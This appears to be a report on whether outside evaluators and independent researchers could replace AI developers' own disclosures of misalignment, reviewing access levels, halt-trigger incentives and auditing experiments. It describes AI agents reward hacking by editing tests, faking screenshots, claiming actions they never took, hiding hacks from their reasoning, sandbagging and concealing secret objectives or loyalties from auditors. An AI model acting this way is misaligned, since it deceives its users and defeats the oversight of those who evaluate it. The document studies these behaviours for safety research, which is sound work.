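# Outside Evaluators and Independent Researchers as a Replacement for AI Developers' Own Reports of Misalignment

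## What developers see that outsiders do not, and why the difference matters

An AI model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Misalignment evidence consists of observations of a model doing so, such as deceiving its users, sabotaging work, or breaking rules that it understands. Much of this evidence has come from the companies that build the models. A developer makes a self-report when it voluntarily publishes misaligned behaviour in its own models, usually in the long safety document that accompanies a new model. The rest of the evidence comes from external evaluators, who are any people or bodies outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. They include government institutes, nonprofit organisations, and academics who work with models the public can use.

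If regulators could stop a company's training because of evidence of misalignment, the company would have a reason not to produce that evidence. It therefore matters how far external evaluators could replace developers' own reports.

Misalignment can take the form of deception, sabotage or reward hacking. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived their operators, or both. In one, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an agent created a fake screenshot. Sabotage means damaging work that the model should be helping with. For example, a model assigned to safety research might deliberately do all of it slightly badly, so that no single failure stands out. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, put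 this first among the pathways to catastrophic harm in a pilot report on its own sabotage risk. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what its author wanted, as when an agent told to fix a faulty program edits the tests so that the faulty program passes. On METR's hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating.

A reward hack is not always evidence of misalignment. An agent may misread its instructions, or stumble on a loophole that it has no way of recognising as one. The chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning and before it answers, usually settles the question if anything does. If the agent wrote that the tests were off limits and then edited them, the case is fairly clear. An observer who has only the edited tests has to guess whether the agent knew they were off limits.

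### How a halt trigger could lead to silence

A halt trigger is a finding that, under an agreement or rule, automatically stops a developer's training or deployment. A company that publishes an embarrassing finding normally gets bad press, but also benefits such as credibility and help from outside researchers. If the finding is a halt trigger, the company could also lose months of training while competitors carry on.

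The company can avoid that cost by delaying a finding, softening it or leaving it out. It can also run fewer tests or keep fewer logs, which is harder to catch because there is no hidden document to leak. Either way, its self-reports stop providing the evidence the trigger depends on. A reader of a reassuring safety document could no longer tell whether the model behaved well or the company had stopped checking. The evidence would then have to come from people who do not bear the cost of the halt.

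A little algebra helps to see what the choice turns on. Let *h* be the cost of a halt to the company and *b* whatever it gains from candour. Let *q* be the chance that the finding comes out anyway, through a leak, an accident or an outside test, and *s* the extra penalty for having hidden it. Publishing costs *h* − *b*. Keeping quiet costs *q*(*h* + *s*) on average. So the company does better by publishing only if

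*b* + *qs* > (1 − *q*)*h*.

With no halt trigger, *h* is close to zero and publishing is easily the better choice. If instead *h* = 100, *b* = 5 and *s* = 50, publishing is better only when *q* is above about 63%. These numbers are invented, but the formula implies that outsiders do not have to find everything. They only have to be likely enough to find any given problem that a company does better by publishing it than by hiding it. A company can lower *q* by keeping outsiders out. The formula does not cover a company that never looked for problems, because it has no findings to hide and a regulator would struggle to impose *s* on it.

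The evidence that companies would behave this way is indirect. In early 2026 Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy, the document that ties its safety measures to its models' abilities, and dropped the promise to pause development if it thought its models unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the original policy had relied on unilateral commitments. The natural reading is that a halt would hurt a company enough that it does not want to be bound to one alone, even when it would itself decide whether the conditions had been met. This is evidence about halting, and it bears only indirectly on reporting.

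Google released its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). Eighteen months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) ran past 90 pages and included an unflattering discovery about the company's own training. How much Google discloses is largely its own choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information already rarely lets a reader judge whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

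The silence would probably be only partial. An agent that fakes screenshots is a bad product, so a company will want to know about it whatever the regulator does. Some staff will also leave and talk about what they saw. Findings from training runs and internal experiments would probably disappear first because they don't involve customers, and outsiders are least able to make these findings themselves.

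### The outside evaluators and their powers

Four organisations do much of the outside testing of the most capable models.

Apollo Research, in London, specialises in testing whether AI models covertly pursue misaligned objectives, which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls scheming behaviours. It started in 2023 with philanthropic grants. It has no legal powers, so it can test only what developers agree to show it.

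METR measures how much work AI agents can do unaided and reviews companies' risk reports, but it has no legal powers. Its funding comes from foundations, private donors, the UK AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. It has no statutory power to require developers to provide models, and works by agreement with them.

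The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a federally funded part of the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tests models under agreements that it cannot compel developers to sign. In 2025, the government shifted CAISI's mandate towards national security.

Funding is perhaps a smaller worry than access. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it does accept free use of the companies' models and, like the other three, needs their consent to see anything the public cannot. According to Brundage and colleagues, the developer and the evaluator usually sign a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer has substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of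 the assessment. One such term is a redaction right, which lets the company remove information from the evaluator's public report. The European Union's AI Office is different. Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, described it as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, starting on 2 August 2026.

### What a developer's staff can observe

A developer's staff see more in the course of their work than any test shows. Anthropic's sabotage report, for instance, drew on a formal alignment audit and monitoring, but also on evidence from training methods and on scattered moments when a model had shown awareness of its situation.

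Outsiders see some of this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews published reports from companies and evaluators to establish what access evaluators had received up to January 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds an unusual case from spring 2026, when METR staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The marks in the table are based mainly on these two sources. "Never" means that the sources contain no known case of outsiders seeing the item, apart from what a company chooses to publish.

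| What staff can observe | Visible to outsiders | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of a released model | Always | Anyone with an account can test it, within usage limits |
| A finished model before its release | Sometimes | In a pre-release test, an evaluation shortly before the model becomes public |
| Raw chain of thought | Sometimes | Some evaluators receive it; access is inconsistent |
| Versions without safety training or filters | Sometimes | By agreement |
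| Unreleased models and their use inside the company | Sometimes | METR, at four companies in 2026 |
| Results of the company's own tests | Sometimes | On one occasion OpenAI simply attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own |
| Systems that monitor AI agents inside the company | Sometimes | METR staff have attacked them as a test, for three weeks at a time |
| Colleagues' knowledge and doubts | Sometimes | Through interviews, or when an evaluator works on site |
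| Full activations of a closed model | Never, by January 2026 | Charnock and colleagues knew of no pilot |
| Detailed make-up of the training data | Never, by January 2026 | Companies have disclosed topics and exclusions at most |
| Training runs in progress, reward settings, small or abandoned experiments | Never | The company decides what to publish |

The last three rows could change, because an embedded evaluator, who works inside a company with access close to that of its staff, may come across things that no earlier arrangement covered. But "sometimes" also leaves out a difference in timing. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls METR's work at the four companies the first systematic study of what new models could get away with before anyone outside knows they exist. For most models, no outsider is present during that period.

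After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which an OpenAI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack, METR set out what an outside investigation of a misbehaving agent would need. According to the technology news site The Decoder, investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fix addresses that cause. Such work could take weeks or months. Better access to the model alone would not provide most of what investigators need, such as staff interviews and information about training.

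### Kinds of access

Evaluators distinguish four kinds of access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to write each possible next word, or some of its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. White-box access includes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the architecture and all the activations. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, documents, logs and staff surrounding the model.

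A black-box test can establish that a model deceived someone in a particular situation, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would not do so in another, because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Log-probabilities make rare behaviour easier to find. If a model has a one in ten thousand chance of taking some damaging step, a tester who can only sample may need tens of thousands of runs to see it, while a tester with log-probabilities can read that probability directly, at least where the step comes down to a single word. Activations let an evaluator build probes, which are small classifiers that check for internal patterns associated with lying. Experiments can measure how much each kind of access improves an audit.

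Charnock and colleagues sort these possibilities into three access levels.

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can query the model, its checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) and a version without harmlessness training, read the chain of thought, and switch the safety filters off. The company supplies the model's standing instructions, an outline of the topics in its training data, and bare assertions about its internal test results.
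- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information. It adds log-probabilities, the responses of the safety filters, the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data, and a detailed description of how the company ran its tests.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. It adds full activations, a breakdown of the training data, and the complete internal reports and transcripts.

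The first two levels come with at least 20 business days of testing, the third with more. The scheme was meant to define "appropriate" access, a term the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses but leaves undefined. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could offer AL2 today. In practice, evaluators have had less access. In 2025 Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo was concerned that the model's low deception rates might be partly due to evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognised or suspected a test. More time and fuller records would have helped evaluators judge whether the model would behave as well when it did not suspect a test.

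Charnock and colleagues designed the three access levels for testing dangerous capabilities, where the aim is to find the most a model can do. Misalignment is more a matter of what a model tends to do and how training made it that way. The labels are also not settled. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, borrow the three levels but put the raw chain of thought at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put it at AL1. So an evaluator who reports "AL1 access" may or may not have read the model's reasoning, which is close to the most important thing to know about a misalignment test.

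### A penalty that reached the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google with Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports an unflattering finding that only a developer could have made. It involves reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A developer can discourage reward hacking at this stage by subtracting points when a grader detects a shortcut. In one case, the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

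To estimate the effect, Google's staff went back to a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes their results. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Silent hacks, which the model did not mention in its reasoning, rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all hacks. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is the best evidence that the penalty caused the change.

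If we treat the 26% as a rise in the number of hacks, which is not quite what Google measured, then roughly 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent, become 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks roughly quadruple, while hacks that the model mentions fall only from 89 to 80. Either the model also became vaguer about the hacks it mentions, or the measures do not match very well. In both cases, someone who monitored only the words in the model's reasoning would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

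To notice this, Google's staff needed several records together:

- the reward settings, to know that the penalty had touched the reasoning at all;
- raw chains of thought from the beginning and the end of the run;
- the solutions themselves, with some way of spotting hacks that did not depend on what the model had written about them;
- a comparable run without the mistake.

They also needed to know that the run existed. An evaluator with AL1 access could in principle read the chain of thought at several checkpoints and see the vocabulary shrink. But those checkpoints would come from the model under evaluation, and no company routinely sends evaluators checkpoints from a small experiment. Even for AL3, Charnock and colleagues do not list reward settings or training logs. An outsider could have full white-box access to the finished model and still have no record of the accident.

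One would expect this effect from the incentives. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If a violation gains *g*, the monitor catches it with probability *p* and the penalty is *c*, breaking the rule raises expected reward whenever *g* > *pc*. Training can then push the agent to lower *p* instead of giving up the violation. A company under a halt trigger faces much the same trade-off, with its publications in place of the chain of thought. Baum also argues that training can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward does not depend directly on the reasoning. Google's comparison run showed no sign of a growing silence of that kind, but it was only one small run.

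Outsiders can sometimes detect a symptom later. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. A benchmark score cannot show whether that ability is related to penalties on reasoning.

Once a developer has reported how a form of misalignment arises, outsiders can test the mechanism for themselves. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned reward hacking in its production training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute followed this up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They ran their own training outside any company's production system and released their code and some of their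 checkpoints. Work like this can establish that reward hacking sometimes leads to wider misalignment, but not that it did so in a particular company's training run. Anthropic's own report was the only source for what happened in its training.

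## Researchers working on models that anyone can use

Researchers can study most leading models without an agreement with any developer. Anyone can pay to use them in a chat window or through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model and collect its answers. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, in which the company further trains a copy of its model on examples the customer supplies. Others publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run. Outsiders have found evidence of misalignment in all of these ways, although a company can change or withdraw any service it sells.

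### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to start behaving badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues, mostly from universities and nonprofits, described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, then one of the company's main commercial models, on about 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some it recommended that AI enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

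The controls make this convincing. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. So insecure code alone does not cause the change, which seems to depend on the assistant in the examples harming someone who trusted it.

Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning at AL2, the middle of their three access levels, and here any paying customer had that access. But this experiment, like the UK institute's experiments on reward hacking, gives no evidence about a company's own training, so it would not have set off a halt trigger. The result is more useful as a warning, because an inspector who knows about the effect can ask whether a company's training data contained anything similar, though only the company can answer.

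### Actions that o3 had not taken

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, found a possible form of deception through conversation alone. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), its researchers talked to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, without giving it a tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, sometimes on its own laptop. In one conversation, it gave a long number and falsely claimed to have checked that it was prime. When the user challenged this, the model blamed a copying mistake. Transluce then had another AI model hold many similar conversations and found that OpenAI's reasoning models invented actions more often than its ordinary chat models.

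The method works because the evaluators know which tools the model has. If it has none, a claim to have run a program is false, and the evaluators can establish that without examining the model's internals.

Transluce needed OpenAI's permission because it was using o3 before release. Without it, the finding would probably have come only a little later, since ordinary users soon ran into similar behaviour. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger thezvi quotes the researcher Peter Wildeford's complaint that o3 "tries to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts".

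Whether o3 was lying is harder to establish. OpenAI does not show customers the model's raw chain of thought, so Transluce could not check whether o3 knew that it had run nothing. Transluce suggested one fairly innocent explanation, which is that o3 could not see its own reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had no record to consult and may have made up a plausible account. OpenAI's staff could test this explanation against the raw reasoning.

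### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan opened in December 2026, compares 20 models on how often their agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's researchers test each model on 25 scenarios and average the share of runs in which it cheated. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Sixteen of the models have closed weights, so Gray Swan presumably relied on commercial services such as the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs to test them.

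| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and the bottom of the table are too large to be chance, but the small ones might be. Each model was tested about five times on each of 25 scenarios, or about 125 runs in total, so 0.8% would be a single case of cheating. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. If a rule halted deployment whenever a model cheated in more than 5% of runs, this test could not establish whether Opus 5.5 had exceeded that limit.

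It is also unclear how much of the cheating is misalignment. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent may have disregarded the other team's work or been careless, and the deletion alone doesn't show which.

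Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to developers, and in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* it offers them findings rigorous enough to cite in the documents that accompany a model. A developer can therefore be a paying client while Gray Swan publicly ranks its models. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which is sensible but makes it hard for other researchers to judge whether the scenarios are fair.

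*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) addressed more directly whether agents knew the rules. Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. In the baseline condition, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Some of those agents may have thought this was allowed. The second set of instructions forbade cheating, and the third also listed the prohibited methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

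The 8.5% is much better evidence of misalignment than the 33.0%, because the agents behind the 8.5% had been given the rule. A developer could have run the same check, but developers see more than outsiders only when they look. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench, a well-known set of cybersecurity tasks, in its safety document for Claude Opus 4.6, with no audit for cheating.

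Auditing every run by hand is slow, and both human inspectors and AI judges make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids these problems by planting shortcuts in coding and computer tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The program does not count shortcuts that Efroni did not plant, but Efroni released all the tasks and records of the runs, so anyone can check the results.

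Public models are also good enough for large controlled experiments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, that tested whether cheating spreads between agents that share their work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. That figure is hard to interpret because the instruction comes close to inviting agents to cheat.

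Cheating also spread between agents, which is more worrying. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

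This experiment required control over what each agent saw, which any customer with enough money can have. Seeing what the developer's own staff can see would have added little.

### Rivals as evaluators

Developers can also act as outside evaluators of each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal misalignment tests on the other's released models, and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 over a public API. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

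On OpenAI's tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, did similarly poorly. Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models raised concerns mainly about misuse. Briefly's news summary *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with dangerous requests, and that no model appeared seriously misaligned.

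One of OpenAI's examples shows how readable reasoning helps evaluators. Opus 4 had instructions to protect a password, and a user tried to trick it into repeating them. In its reasoning, the model recognised the trick and decided to return nothing. It then told the user that their input did not match the password, and included the password in its answer. An evaluator who saw only the answer might have suspected that the model had given in to the user, but the reasoning suggests that it made a mistake.

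A rival developer has the expertise to build such tests and the money to run them, but its tests fit its own models best. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave Claude models hostile conversations that its testers had developed against particular models, mostly OpenAI's own. The Claude models did very well. OpenAI acknowledged that this was expected, since another company's models may have weaknesses that those conversations don't test.

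Rivals also have mixed motives. Each company has a reason to be lenient while the other is testing its models. Under a halt trigger, it would also have a reason to be harsh, because a halt would slow a competitor. The arrangement also depends on goodwill. Briefly reports that Anthropic revoked the special access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use.

### What a released model leaves out

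Most of this evidence comes after the model is already in use. A company can still respond by fixing the model, withdrawing it or training the next one differently. But the evidence comes too late to stop the training that caused the problem, and it doesn't help with anything the model did inside the company before release.

The most capable models may not be public. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause may well be good for safety, but while it lasts, independent researchers can study only older Anthropic models, and the gap between what they can observe and what the company's staff can observe probably grows.

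Even when a model is public, a researcher's requests may not all reach it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Suppose that a model cheats in 10% of runs, that the weaker model behind it cheats in 2%, and that the safeguards divert 30% of the runs. The researcher would then record

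0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%,

and would underestimate the first model's cheating by about a quarter. These numbers are invented, and the error could go the other way if the weaker model behaved worse. It is probably largest in tests that involve dangerous subjects, since the safeguards exist to catch those. If the company marks each diverted request, the researcher can discard it, but the remaining runs no longer represent the full range of tasks.

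Evaluation awareness affects tests of public models as well, and a researcher who cannot read the reasoning has little chance of noticing it.

### Terms of service and the safe harbour

Misalignment research can look like abuse. A researcher may need to trick a model, train it to misbehave or send it thousands of hostile requests, and a company's terms of service can forbid all of these. In September 2024 Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had warned users who tried to make o1, its first reasoning model, reveal its raw reasoning, and had threatened to cut off their access. The raw reasoning would have best helped an outsider interpret the model's behaviour.

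Earlier that year, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) had called on companies to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith evaluation in the public interest, provided that researchers followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts. The proposal's most important condition was that companies should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. This condition would matter even more under a halt trigger, because a company facing months of lost training would otherwise judge whether the person who found the problem had acted in good faith.

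Since then, companies have mostly expanded access for researchers they choose. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give selected researchers free credits for their models. The two companies relaxed their safeguards for each other in 2025, and OpenAI later signed contracts with outside assessors, including Transluce. These arrangements don't give other researchers the general protection proposed in 2024.

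The restrictions are unlikely to affect experiments like Vaid's and Efroni's, because an agent doing a normal coding task looks like any other customer's agent. They are much more likely to affect attempts to extract hidden reasoning or to train a model to behave badly.

### Models with published weights

Published weights remove most of these obstacles. The researcher has white-box access, no company can close the account or divert a request, and the model stays the same throughout the work.

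Such models also let outsiders investigate why misalignment happens. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Testing such an explanation requires measuring what changes inside the model, which outsiders cannot do with GPT-4o.

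Several Chinese open-weight models give false answers about censored subjects. Researchers can test lie detectors on these models because they already know the true answers and don't have to train the models to lie.

Some such findings carry over to closed models better than others. Emergent misalignment appeared in models from two companies that trained them separately, so the effect is probably fairly general. Rates of misbehaviour vary too much between models to carry over well. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's tests cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even among Google's Gemini models, the rates ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. A regulator who wanted to know how often a particular closed model cheats would need access to that model.

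## Experiments that vary how much an auditor can see

A regulator deciding what access to demand would want to know how much each kind of access helps auditors. Researchers cannot measure this with released models, because nobody knows for certain what there is to find in them. They instead train a model, called a model organism, to misbehave in a way they have chosen. They then vary what the auditors can see, without telling them what the misbehavior is.

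### Auditing games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the secret aim of pleasing the automated graders that score models during training. The model first learned about faults in these graders, partly from documents the researchers made up, and then practised exploiting some of those faults. It also learned not to admit the aim when asked. Four teams that knew nothing about this training then searched for worrying behaviour, and three found the aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

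Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team that failed had only API access, while a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded. The difference in access probably mattered because a team with the data could search it and find documents about faulty graders, and a team with the weights could use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that a person can interpret. A team with neither had to get the model to reveal its aim in conversation, which it had learned not to do.

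Only one team had restricted access, so bad luck or less skill might explain its failure. The game also cannot show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the other teams received both.

Auditors did much worse in a harder game. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI split into opposing teams. A red team trained five models, two that secretly underperformed on some tests, which is called sandbagging, and three harmless decoys. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and run probes on their activations. It classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three decoys. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly,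 slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

The probes reacted to odd habits the red team had given its models, such as overusing double negatives. Training was more useful. After a single correct demonstration of a test question, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. But the decoys sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

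The decoys matter for a halt trigger because they test whether auditors accuse harmless models. A regulator who relied on the blue team's first verdicts would have halted three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Marks and colleagues' teams could not accuse a harmless model, because their game did not include one.

### What the auditor already knows

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) kept the auditors' access constant and varied what the auditors knew. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise it behaved normally. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to trigger it.

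Auditors used five fixed black-box techniques, including direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer for it. They found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a hidden aim or a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of user would trigger it. When they knew the name of the politician the model was loyal to, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts, and most techniques still failed. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also found nothing without the name.

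Inspecting the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate how concerning each conversation was in random samples of the training data. The model picked out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were common.

This probably overstates how much an auditor could learn about an accident from the data. The planted conversations encouraged political violence, so a reader would notice them. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning was in the reward settings, and an inspector could have read every training example without finding it.

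### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues varied access together with two other resources. Data is the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has, and compute is the size of the auditor's own detector. Their method has five main steps:

1. Choose a question whose answer the researcher knows, such as whether a reply is a lie, and a way to score the auditor's answers.
2. Build a probe, here a small neural network that turns whatever the auditor can see into an answer.
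3. Pick several amounts of each resource and list every combination, which gives a grid.
4. Train and test the probe at each point on the grid, try different designs, and keep the best score.
5. Join the combinations that score equally well. These level curves work like contour lines on a map, and following one shows how much extra data makes up for less access.

The researcher needs full access and the correct answers to draw the curves, so the method helps plan an audit but cannot replace one. A better-designed probe might also perform better with the same resources.

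They applied it to three tasks. In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers. More data and larger probes helped most, and seeing inside the classifier barely helped. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. This is closer to what a regulator would worry about if a finding could halt a company. Across 1,500 small classifiers, an auditor that saw only the final prediction could do no better than guess, however much data or compute it had. Each additional kind of access helped, except access to the middle hidden layer. The layer nearest the input was especially useful, presumably because it retained information about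 the input the classifier had actually received. These classifiers took only five numbers as input, so the result is weak evidence about how easily a company could fake a language model's activations.

The lie-detection task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a simple statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Its training data consisted of 100 to 3,000 transcripts labelled as honest or lying.

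The table gives the largest probe's average AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each column adds to the access in the column before it.

| Model | Transcripts | Reply text | Word probabilities | One hidden layer | Six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 100 | 0.614 | 0.691 | 0.849 | 0.896 |
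| Mistral 24B | 3,000 | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 27B | 100 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.930 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 27B | 3,000 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 100 | 0.688 | 0.728 | 0.936 | 0.946 |
| Llama 70B | 3,000 | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 72B | 100 | 0.697 | 0.701 | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 3,000 | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Most of the benefit of seeing inside a model came from the layer nearest the output. The other five layers added little, except on Mistral. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

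The exchange rate is how many times more transcripts an auditor needs to make up for not seeing a hidden layer. On Gemma it was about thirty, since 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.932 and 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.930. On Mistral it was nearer ten, since 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities (0.856) slightly beat 100 with a hidden layer (0.849). On Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored only 0.884, far below the 0.983 that 100 transcripts reached with a hidden layer. A regulator could not use one rate for every model, and would need white-box access to a model to work out its rate.

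The comparison also puts black-box auditors at a disadvantage, because the probe received the reply text as a compressed word count. In one transcript, Llama said that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. Anyone who knows some geography would spot that lie, and so would another language model, but a word count contains very little of the information needed to detect it.

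Goyal and colleagues then tested the trained probes on three unfamiliar kinds of lie:

- denying knowledge to a user who had announced a harmful purpose;
- choosing a wrong answer in a multiple-choice test for such a user;
- claiming the opposite of the model's usual description of itself.

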